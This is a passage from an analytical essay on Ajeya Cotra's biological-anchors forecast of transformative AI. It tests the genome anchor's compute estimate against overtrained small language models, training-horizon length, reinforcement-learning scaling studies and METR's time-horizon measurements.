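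The compute figures also omit different contributions from larger models. Meta pruned Llama 3.2 1B from a larger network, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 partly on text written by larger models. These omissions are small compared with the gap between the figures and the anchor's median. Even if Qwen3-0.6B's total included the pre-training of all eight Qwen3 models, about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the anchor's median would be 160 million times that total.

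### Where size stops determining compute

To get from a model's size to its training compute, a forecaster has to assume something about the amount of data. Suppose developers train every model on the same number of tokens per parameter, m. Then D = m × P, and the compute formula becomes

C ≈ 6 × m × P²

If the number of tokens per parameter is fixed, a model's size determines its training compute. For a model with 750 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives 6.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training the same model on 36 trillion tokens raises the ratio to 48,000 tokens per parameter and the compute to 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, 2,400 times as much.

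Real models near this size differ in the same way. Training LFM2-700M took 27 times as much compute as training the 749-million-parameter model from Sardana and colleagues, although LFM2-700M is 7% smaller.

When a developer trains models of every size on the same full corpus, compute grows in proportion to the parameter count P, instead of P² as it would with a constant number of tokens per parameter. Qwen3-8B has about 13 times as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B and took about 13 times as much compute to train, instead of 178 times as much.

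The genome anchor makes the same kind of assumption in the term K × P^α, which calculates the number of data points from P, the parameter count taken from the genome. Overtraining invalidates this calculation, but it doesn't affect whether 750 million is the right number of parameters. The rest of the estimate only multiplies the data points by the compute each one takes.

Cotra's term, however, stands for the data a model needs, while the token counts in the table show how much data developers chose to use. Alibaba could have stopped training Qwen3-0.6B much earlier and lost little, since most of the possible gain comes in the first few hundred billion tokens, according to the refitted scaling law. So the size of a small model no longer predicts how much compute a company will use to train it. Size could still predict how much data a genome-like model would need, and small language models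 are weak evidence about that.

A forecaster cannot ignore the parameter count and look at compute alone either, because a model's ability also depends on how the developer divides the compute between model size and training data. The compute used to train Qwen3-0.6B would have been enough to train a far more capable model with 33 billion parameters.

### The gap that overtraining leaves

Even when trained on 36 trillion tokens, a language model with 750 million parameters uses about 19 billion times less training compute than the genome anchor's median. Training compute is operations per subjective second multiplied by subjective seconds of experience, so the gap can be split into a ratio for each.

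| | Model trained on 15 billion tokens | Model trained on 36 trillion tokens | Genome anchor | Gap left at 36 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per subjective second | 1.35 × 10¹⁰ | 1.35 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁶ | 740,000 times |
| Experience (subjective seconds) | 5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 25,000 times |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.6 × 10²³ | 3 × 10³³ | 19 billion times |

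The language model's operations per subjective second are 6 per parameter per token, multiplied by 750 million parameters and three tokens per subjective second. Its experience in subjective seconds is the number of tokens divided by three. A different conversion from tokens to seconds would change how the gap is split between these two figures but not its total, because the conversion cancels out when they are multiplied.

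Overtraining has greatly narrowed the gap in experience between small language models and the genome anchor. A small model can now train on 36 trillion tokens, which is about 380,000 years of reading, or roughly 12,000 human lifetimes, counting 32 years as a lifetime as Cotra does. She estimated about 100 lifetimes for GPT-3, 200 for OpenAI's Dota model, and 10,000 for AlphaStar, a game-playing system from 2019. The genome anchor's median implies about 300 million lifetimes, mainly because each data point lasts years.

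Training on more text has not narrowed the gap in operations, because it does not increase the operations per token. Training the language model takes 18 operations per parameter per subjective second, against 13 million in the anchor. The language model's figure includes the backward pass, while Cotra used the same 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second for training as for running the model. If she had tripled that figure for training, this gap would be a factor of 2.2 million.

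Text alone could not close the rest of the gap. Training an ordinary model of this size with 3 × 10³³ FLOP would take about 7 × 10²³ tokens, which eight billion people reading nonstop would need almost 900,000 years to finish. The extra text would also barely improve the model, since its loss gets close to its floor long before that.

Closing either part by itself would take much less compute than the anchor's median:

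- An ordinary language model of 750 million parameters with the anchor's full 10 billion years of experience would take about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 100 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B.
- A model with 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second and the experience in 36 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Uncertainty about the genome cannot account for the gap either. Even with 750 thousand parameters, the bottom of Cotra's range, her formula would give about 1.2 × 10³¹ FLOP, which is 70 million times the overtrained model's training compute.

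This comparison applies to a compact, genome-like model. If the genome only limits the long-horizon data that an ordinary network needs, most of the 740,000-fold gap in operations comes from the difference in size, since that network has 400,000 times as many parameters as the small language model.

### When a better recipe raises the estimate

After Hoffmann and colleagues published the 20-to-1 rule in 2022, people who used Cotra's forecast argued about whether the rule should move it earlier or later. Cotra had assumed that data needs grow with the 0.8 power of model size, but the new result suggested a power of about 1. Under the steeper law, an ordinary network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs about 12 times as much data, which raises the compute estimate and moves the forecast date later.

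Yet the same experiments showed that developers could reach any given loss with less compute than they had thought, which should bring capable models sooner. The two conclusions conflict because Cotra derived the parameter count from the brain and held it fixed. Her method estimates when a developer can afford to train a model that takes a certain amount of compute to run, and it does not count a smaller model that performs equally well. A discovery that improves performance at every level of compute can therefore move the forecast to a later date.

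One remedy is to lower the parameter count. Animals cannot easily get more data, since doubling their experience would take a life twice as long or senses that take in twice as much. Evolution may therefore have made the brain larger than it would need to be with unlimited data, and a network trained on trillions of tokens might match it with far fewer parameters. This argument is weaker if evolution counts as part of the training, because a newborn brain is not blank. In that case the brain had an enormous amount of data and may have been limited by its size instead, which suggests raising the parameter count.

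A second reply is that a small model trained for longer may match a larger one on existing tasks but still learn new ones more slowly. Cotra expected long horizons because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills efficiently. If efficient learning depends on size, a small model overtrained to match a larger one's loss would not be an adequate substitute for it. The overtraining experiments measured loss and test scores, so they do not settle this.

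One could also give the 2022 result little weight in either direction, because it describes a particular kind of network learning from web text, and a transformative model might use other data and a different design. Cotra had already treated the exponent as uncertain, so a value of 1 was not very surprising under her model.

The genome anchor's parameter count can't be lowered, because it is based on the size of the genome. At this size, the compute estimate depends much more on the ratio of data to parameters than on the exponent, which has little effect. The 20-to-1 rule raises the estimate almost ninefold. Applying the 48,000-to-1 ratio of a genome-sized model trained on 36 trillion tokens would raise it about 20,000-fold, to 6 × 10³⁷ FLOP, close to Cotra's median for ordinary networks with long horizons.

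That last figure is not a serious estimate, because a token of text is very different from a data point that lasts for years, but it does show a fault in the method. Each additional trillion tokens makes a 750-million-parameter model slightly better, but a forecaster who used the developers' ratio in the formula would conclude each time that transformative AI was further away.

### Why the forecast as a whole missed

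Cotra's combined forecast gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reviewed it in 2026 and judged that date about twenty years too late. He attributed the error mainly to algorithmic progress, which lets developers train an equally good model with less compute.

His evidence came from a 2025 study by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data to check Tom Davidson's later version of the forecast. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute (physical compute multiplied by gains in efficiency) to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Their forecasts of company spending and falling compute prices were fairly close, but they ignored that training runs would get longer. They also expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, while the measured gain was about 200%.

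The shortfall is about threefold a year, which compounds to a factor of about 230 in five years. On a logarithmic scale, the error in algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three quarters of the yearly shortfall. Cotra's genome-sized parameter count is uncertain by three orders of magnitude in each direction, which changes her estimate by about the same factor. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, its date for full automation of the economy moved from about 2040 to late 2034. When he also updated the estimate of how much AI research current systems can automate, the date moved to about 2030.

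Cotra relied on one paper, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, with a halving time of two to three years, because researchers cannot directly optimise a task that no model can yet do. Later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. By 2019, matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few large gains left, while many remained at the frontier.

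Cotra had also said that she spent the least time on this part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed early on that it was weakly supported, but only as an aside in a critique focused on hardware prices. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research objected that Cotra's forecast was too confident because she had used single values for such growth rates instead of ranges. Alexander thinks a formal sensitivity analysis with ranges might have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithmic progress.

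In Alexander's account, the choice of anchors mattered much less than the growth rates. The high and low anchors roughly cancel, and keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. Alexander leaves open whether the averaging worked as intended or Cotra was lucky. The growth rates, which explain much of why the dates moved, are the only part that anyone has been able to check. The estimate that a transformative model would take 3 × 10³³ FLOP remains untested, because nobody has yet trained a model that everyone accepts as transformative.

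Alexander later passed on a related criticism in *Open Thread 422* (2026). David Schneider-Joseph, a reader, pointed out that Cotra had judged the efficiency of machines against brains partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Such comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they are a poor measure of machine learning in 2020 specifically. If he is right, it is unclear which year a forecaster should start counting algorithmic progress from. The problem also affects the genome anchor through its figure of 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second, which accounts for most of the gap between the anchor and real small models.

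### How much a 10% hypothesis can matter

Cotra's combined forecast is a weighted average of the distributions for her six hypotheses, with another 10% for the possibility that all of them are too low. The genome anchor has a weight of 10%, so changing its estimate can change the probability that a given amount of compute is enough by at most ten percentage points.

Lowering the genome anchor's estimate would hardly move the median of the combined distribution, while raising it by several orders of magnitude would move the median up somewhat. The genome anchor and the two hypotheses with lower medians have a total weight of 35%, so the combined median probably falls within the medium-horizon network hypothesis, whose own median is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Most of the genome anchor's probability already lies below that figure.

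Rapid growth in compute reduces the effect further. If the genome anchor were the entire forecast, raising it ninefold to match the 20-to-1 rule would delay the forecast date by less than two years at the 3.6-fold yearly growth that Cotra and Davidson expected, and by about one year at the measured 10.7-fold. Even the 20,000-fold increase would delay it by only about four years at the measured rate.

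Alexander had already experimented with the weights in *Biological Anchors*, his 2022 post on the forecast. He appears to have set the genome anchor's weight to zero, raised the human-lifetime anchor's, and changed several economic assumptions, including a tenfold cut in the share of national income a developer would spend. The forecast's median moved from 2052 to about 2065. Because he made these changes together, the test does not isolate the effect of the genome anchor, but it limits how much of the thirteen-year shift could be due to that anchor, which had a tenth of the weight.

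His doubts in that post were about using the genome to set the parameter count, and evidence from overtrained models does not bear on that step. The Japanese canopy plant has a genome about fifty times larger than ours, and much of the human genome has nothing to do with intelligence. With a parameter count fifty times larger, Cotra's formula would give an estimate about 23 times higher. He also noted that a compact program has to grow into a brain before anyone can judge it, and that evolution had time for this but developers probably do not.

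## Token count or horizon length: what drives the genome anchor's estimate

Alibaba trained Qwen3-0.6B on 36 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion subjective seconds of reading. In Cotra's formula, total experience is the number of data points multiplied by the horizon, which is the length of each data point. A token count gives only the total. If every token is a data point, the text gives a genome-sized model 48,000 data points per parameter. If a data point lasts about two hours, the text contains 1.7 billion of them, the number her median implies. If it lasts five and a half years, the text contains about 70,000, or one for every 11,000 parameters.

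### The estimate at different horizons

The table holds the number of data points at 1.7 billion and varies only their length. The third column uses Cotra's 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second. The last column uses 1.35 × 10¹⁰, the compute per subjective second for training an ordinary language model with 750 million parameters.

| Length of one data point | Same experience in tokens of text | Compute at 10¹⁶ per second (FLOP) | Compute for a small language model (FLOP) |
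|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 5 billion | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1 hour | 18 trillion | 6.1 × 10²⁸ | 8.3 × 10²² |
| 8.8 hours | 160 trillion | 5.4 × 10²⁹ | 7.3 × 10²³ |
| 1 month | 13 quadrillion | 4.5 × 10³¹ | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 5.5 years | 870 quadrillion | 3 × 10³³ | 3.9 × 10²⁷ |

The estimate grows by a factor of 170 million from the first row to the last. Going from 20 to 48,000 tokens per parameter, the most that models of about this size have been overtrained, multiplies compute by only 2,400.

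The estimate also depends on compute per second. With an hour-long horizon, the small language model needs less compute than Alibaba used to train Qwen3-0.6B. With the same horizon at 10¹⁶ operations per second, training takes about 1,600 times as much compute as it did for Llama 3.1 405B.

The genome anchor has only a long-horizon version, because evolution's feedback came once a generation. A forecaster who shortens the horizon to an hour but still uses 750 million has much less justification for that number.

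### Why Cotra expected years

Cotra chose a horizon of years because she thought a transformative model would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, an ability that natural selection could improve only once a generation. Other animals have some of this ability, such as dogs, which learn over months to guide blind people or herd sheep.

She also described what training with such a long horizon might look like. Many copies of a model could compete and cooperate in simulated worlds for several subjective years at a time, or a model could spend a few subjective years on a theorem or a novel before a person judged the result. The model would have to run far faster than a human, because even at a thousand times human speed, one data point lasting five and a half subjective years would take two days.

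Cotra gave several reasons why the horizon might be much shorter. One is that people can reward behaviour before its benefits arrive, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing their teeth. A developer could also train a model on short steps of reasoning, chain many steps together to reach a hard decision, and then train the model to make the same decision directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games in a similar way. Some skills may also generalise from short problems to long ones, as arithmetic does.

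Long-horizon skills may also be simple. Cotra imagines a robot that must learn to control a complicated body and then discover that walking left for 10,000 steps earns a reward. Learning to move is hard but gives quick feedback, and learning to keep going left takes very few examples. If one data point in a million lasts 10,000 steps and the rest last one, the average horizon is about 1.01 steps. OpenAI's Dota model beat strong human players with a horizon of about two minutes in games that lasted about twenty, because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

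The average horizon is much longer if long data points make up a larger share. If 1% of them last five and a half years and the rest are short, the average is about 20 days. Cotra was unsure which case was right. She thought developers would need years to build the tools for shortening horizons, so horizons of a few minutes were more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020. She put 20% weight on the short-horizon version of the ordinary network, 30% on the medium-horizon version and 15% on the long-horizon version.

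### Experiments on horizon and data

Her formula assumes that data needs grow in proportion to the horizon. Most scaling studies of reinforcement learning can't test this because, as *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?* points out, they use games of a fixed length and vary the amount of training.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, varied the horizon itself. Their model saw one handwritten digit at each step and received a reward immediately if it named the digit correctly. The researchers then made the task artificially long by having the training algorithm credit each reward to earlier actions as well, over a window of about h steps. Most of that credit is misplaced, since naming one digit has no effect on the next, so the algorithm needs more examples to average out the errors. They showed that the noise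 in each training update is approximately

Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2)

Here Σ is the noise that comes with the task and Π measures the noise from misplaced credit. The noise from misplaced credit disappears when h is 1 and grows in proportion to h when h is large. A developer can cancel extra noise by using proportionally more data, so the data needed should be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. Hilton and colleagues varied h from 1 to 256 and counted the steps needed to reach 99% accuracy. The results followed this rule closely, though less well at short horizons and for larger models.

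Suppose the fixed part of the data requirement is 1,000 times the amount that each extra step adds. Lengthening the horizon from 1 step to 1,000 then only doubles the data needed, and lengthening it to a million steps multiplies the data by 1,000. A forecaster who measured the data needed at one step and multiplied by the horizon would overestimate the million-step requirement a thousandfold. Hilton and colleagues could not tell whether the fixed part becomes negligible in realistic tasks. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) draws on their work to argue that developers should adjust the length of a model's training episodes to its ability.

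The digit experiment may also understate the effect of a long horizon, because the model never has to search for a successful course of action. *h1* (2025) analyses tasks in which a model earns a reward only if every step is correct. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, a model completes a 5-step task 59% of the time but a 50-step task only 0.5% of the time. The amount of data needed can then grow much faster than the horizon, unless the developer uses a curriculum, starting with short tasks and lengthening them as the model improves.

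Hilton and colleagues found that the amount of training needed varies widely across real tasks. A model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digits at a horizon of one step. They think longer horizons could explain such differences, but the tasks differ in other ways too.

Another of their results could be a more direct problem for the genome anchor. Their networks did more computation per parameter in some experiments than in others, and the best model sizes lined up better when they measured size by operations per prediction instead of by parameters. They suggest that operations may be the better measure whenever computation per parameter varies a lot. In the genome anchor, each parameter takes part in 13 million operations per subjective second. If the amount of data a model needs depends on its computation, a genome-like model needs as much data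 as an ordinary network of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, which raises the anchor's estimate by a factor of about 30,000. The evidence comes from small image networks, where the difference came partly from how the researchers counted parameters, so it is only a reason to suspect that the anchor's estimate is too low.

Epoch AI's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* reviews the wider evidence on whether a task's horizon predicts the compute needed to learn it, and tentatively concludes that forecasters can't use the idea for numerical estimates. Measuring a horizon takes careful experiments, and published measurements of how data needs grow with model size disagree widely. Developers can also teach a model a long task with less compute by first training it on shorter ones. The review leans towards shorter horizons, partly because a person learning to run a company gets much of the useful feedback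 long before the company succeeds or fails. It suggests dividing training into phases and estimating the compute for each separately.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that a model's average reward did not extrapolate to larger training runs, but a rating like those used for chess players did. It argues that no scaling law holds for every kind of task, which is another reason to doubt a single rule for a transformative model.

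### Whether text can stand in for hour-long episodes

A forecaster might treat 36 trillion tokens of text as 1.7 billion episodes of about two hours, since both contain the same amount of experience. There are some good reasons to do so. Text records long projects. A novel keeps its characters consistent over hundreds of pages, and a scientific paper reports the outcome of months of work. A model that learns to predict such writing imitates people who were pursuing long-term goals, which is one of Cotra's ways to shorten a horizon. As Epoch notes, developers have repeatedly turned long-horizon problems into short-horizon ones, and language-model training is an example.

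But the model gets feedback after every token, which is why Epoch gives pre-training a horizon of 1. Two hours of reading is about 21,000 tokens, and the model's prediction of each token has its own loss. Most of these predictions depend mainly on nearby words, so training improves grammar long before it improves the plot of a novel. Cotra likewise expected models to be best at the skills they practise most.

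The passages that small models train on are also too short. The first stage of Qwen3's pre-training used passages of 4,096 tokens, or about 23 minutes of reading. The long-context stage used passages of up to 32,768 tokens, about three hours, but trained on only hundreds of billions of tokens in total. Even 900 billion tokens would make only about 27 million passages of that length, or 1.6% of the 1.7 billion that the anchor requires.

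Text also leaves out much of what makes long experience useful. A published proof rarely includes the failed attempts that taught its author what to try next, and a model trained on it takes no actions and sees no consequences. An overtrained model has therefore had a huge amount of short-horizon practice and very little long-horizon practice. That could still be enough if most abilities transfer from short tasks to long ones. But then a developer would need far fewer than 1.7 billion long episodes, and we couldn't work out how many from the number of bytes in the genome.

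### Learning a new video game

Cotra's mouse test compares two estimates of the compute needed to train a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. Both assume hour-long data points and a model that runs at 10¹¹ operations per subjective second, about a tenth the rate of a mouse brain. Training an ordinary network of about 3 billion parameters takes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at her price per FLOP. If the genome sets the amount of data, 750 million data points are enough, and the compute falls to 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Because the second figure was so low, she counted researchers' failure to build such learners as evidence against the genome anchor.

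Part of the difference comes from an inconsistency. For the ordinary network she used 1,700 × P^0.8 data points, or about 22 per parameter. For the genome version she used one per parameter. The table applies both rules to both versions:

| Rule for the amount of data | Ordinary network, 3 billion parameters | Genome sets the data, 750 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 × P^0.8 | 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP ($230 million) | 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP ($76 million) |
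| One data point per parameter | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP ($11 million) | 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP ($2.7 million) |

Under either rule, the genome version needs only three or four times less compute than the ordinary one, instead of about 85 times less. If a price of $230 million explains why nobody had succeeded, $76 million explains it almost as well. The failure in 2020 is therefore weaker evidence against the genome anchor than Cotra thought.

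Small language models have since passed the lower of Cotra's two compute estimates, 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Training Qwen3-0.6B took half that amount, and training Qwen3-1.7B took more than the full amount. Llama 3 8B matches the test in more than total compute. Training it took 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per subjective second, close to Cotra's figure, and its 15 trillion tokens are equivalent to 1.4 billion hours of reading, almost twice the 750 million hours in her calculation.

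If an hour of reading were as good as an hour of play, Llama 3 8B should be able to learn a new game in about an hour. Its published scores don't measure this ability, since they come from exam questions, reading tests and short programs. Cotra noted that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, but mostly tasks that a person could do in under a minute from the description alone. Llama 3 8B also had a context window of 8,192 tokens, about 45 minutes of reading, so it could not hold a full hour of experience.

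A failure would be hard to interpret, because it might mean that the genome anchor underestimates the data needed, or only that text doesn't teach a model to learn from experience. Llama 3 8B is also an ordinary network, so the test could bear only on the interpretation in which the genome limits the amount of long-horizon data. The mouse is an uncertain benchmark too. Cotra noted that the tricks mice learn are simpler than video games, though she expected a model trained specifically to learn games to do better than a mouse.

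A fairer test would train a model directly on learning new games. Hilton and colleagues estimate that with ordinary training, even an infinitely wide network would need 18 million steps to reach a score of about 20 on the game StarPilot. That is about 10,000 times as many steps as a person needs, since people reach that score after a few rounds. However, their networks started from scratch and had to learn to see, which people can already do.

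*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) comes closer to the test. Its method, ORBIT, has a language model play the same game several times in a row with the earlier rounds in view, and rewards it for the total score. The model trains on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, then is tested on games it has not seen, such as Mastermind and mazes. To do well, it must learn each game while playing, as in the meta-learning that Cotra described, although these games are much simpler than those in her example.

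### Training on hour-long tasks

Developers now train language models on tasks that take about an hour at human reading speed. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) trained a model to carry out tasks in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, and rewarded it only for the final outcome. The average attempt used 10,979 tokens, or about 61 subjective minutes. The main run made 259,200 attempts in about 2,690 processor hours.

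The genome anchor's 1.7 billion data points would be about 6,600 times as many attempts as the run made. If each attempt took the same processor time, they would take about 18 million processor hours, nearly three times what Meta used to train Llama 3 70B. A large developer could afford that, but finding enough varied tasks would be harder, because the run had only 90 training tasks and the model tried each one 2,880 times. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, makes a similar point about video games. There aren't a billion of them, and playing a billion for ten hours each would take ten billion hours. Those hours would take only about 5 × 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary 750-million-parameter model, less than Meta used for Llama 3 8B, but about 4 × 10²⁹ for a model with brain-scale compute.

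A single pass-or-fail reward at the end also gives the model at most one bit of information. In ordinary pre-training, the same 11,000 tokens at a loss of 2 nats per token would carry about 30,000 bits, though many of those bits concern details that don't matter for the task. Cotra defines a data point as the amount of experience needed to judge a change, so noisy or rare rewards can make the effective horizon longer than one attempt.

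Reinforcement learning has scaled poorly so far. OpenAI's charts for its o1 and o3 reasoning models suggest that raising the score on a competition mathematics test from about 26% to 88% took roughly 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Letting a finished model reason for about 100 times longer raised scores by a similar amount. Developers could make such large increases because they began with very little reinforcement learning compared with pre-training, but by 2025 xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggested that the two used about the same compute. These results come from mathematics problems and do not vary the horizon, so they show that training on final outcomes takes a lot of compute, but not how that amount grows with a task's length.

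Researchers are trying to reduce the compute needed for long-horizon training by giving feedback sooner, as Cotra expected. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) compares a model's partial work with a reference solution and rewards each segment for the progress it adds, so even a failed attempt earns some credit. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) grades each part of a task and has the model retry from the point where it went wrong. On three shorter tasks, each training step took 1.6 to 2.4 times as long as in ordinary training. On a task of about 33 turns, a step took 11% less time, because the retries repeated only the last part. The paper measured gains in reward at an equal number of steps, so its results don't show which method is better for the same compute.

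If these methods work broadly, long-horizon training could stay a small part of total training. The AppWorld run used 3.47 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of the 36 trillion in Qwen3's pre-training. A model that learned its general skills from text and its long-horizon skills from a run of that size would have an average horizon of about one token, so the genome anchor, which assumes a horizon of years, would greatly overstate its compute. However, the AppWorld tasks are much narrower than the work of a transformative model, so they don't show that such a small run would be enough for one.

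### METR's time horizon

The word "horizon" now usually refers to the time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It describes what a finished model can do, while Cotra's effective horizon describes how much experience each data point in training contains. In December 2025, METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes (range 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes). It raised the figure the next month, when it adopted a new version of its test set. Using 4 hours 49 minutes as H in Cotra's formula would cut the genome anchor's estimate by a factor of 10,000, but the result would be meaningless because H is a different quantity.

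A model's time horizon can grow without any change in the length of its training episodes. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives a simple explanation, in which a task consists of independent steps and fails if any step fails. With an error rate of ε per step, a model has a 50% chance of completing about 0.69/ε steps. That is about 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 690 at 0.1%. Short-horizon training that makes each step more reliable therefore lets a model finish longer tasks. This supports Cotra's idea that skills learned on short tasks may generalise to longer ones, although real steps are not independent and people can often notice and correct their mistakes.

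The two measures are still related. AI Futures Project uses Cotra's definition to explain that models struggle with long tasks because developers train them mostly on next-token prediction and other work that is quick to grade. It acknowledges that its own use of the term differs from hers.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that METR's results rule out Cotra's horizon of seconds, because models already do most tasks that take people seconds and have not transformed the economy. He also doubts that a transformative model needs a horizon of years, because most human projects take less time or can pass from one person to another.

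METR's measurements can't settle either question. Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis describes the feedback in training, and a model trained that way could still do long tasks if it were large enough. The hypothesis's median estimate of training compute is about 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 methods, far more than any publicly known training run has used. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that METR's test set has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so it contains no example of the months-long learning that led Cotra to expect long horizons.
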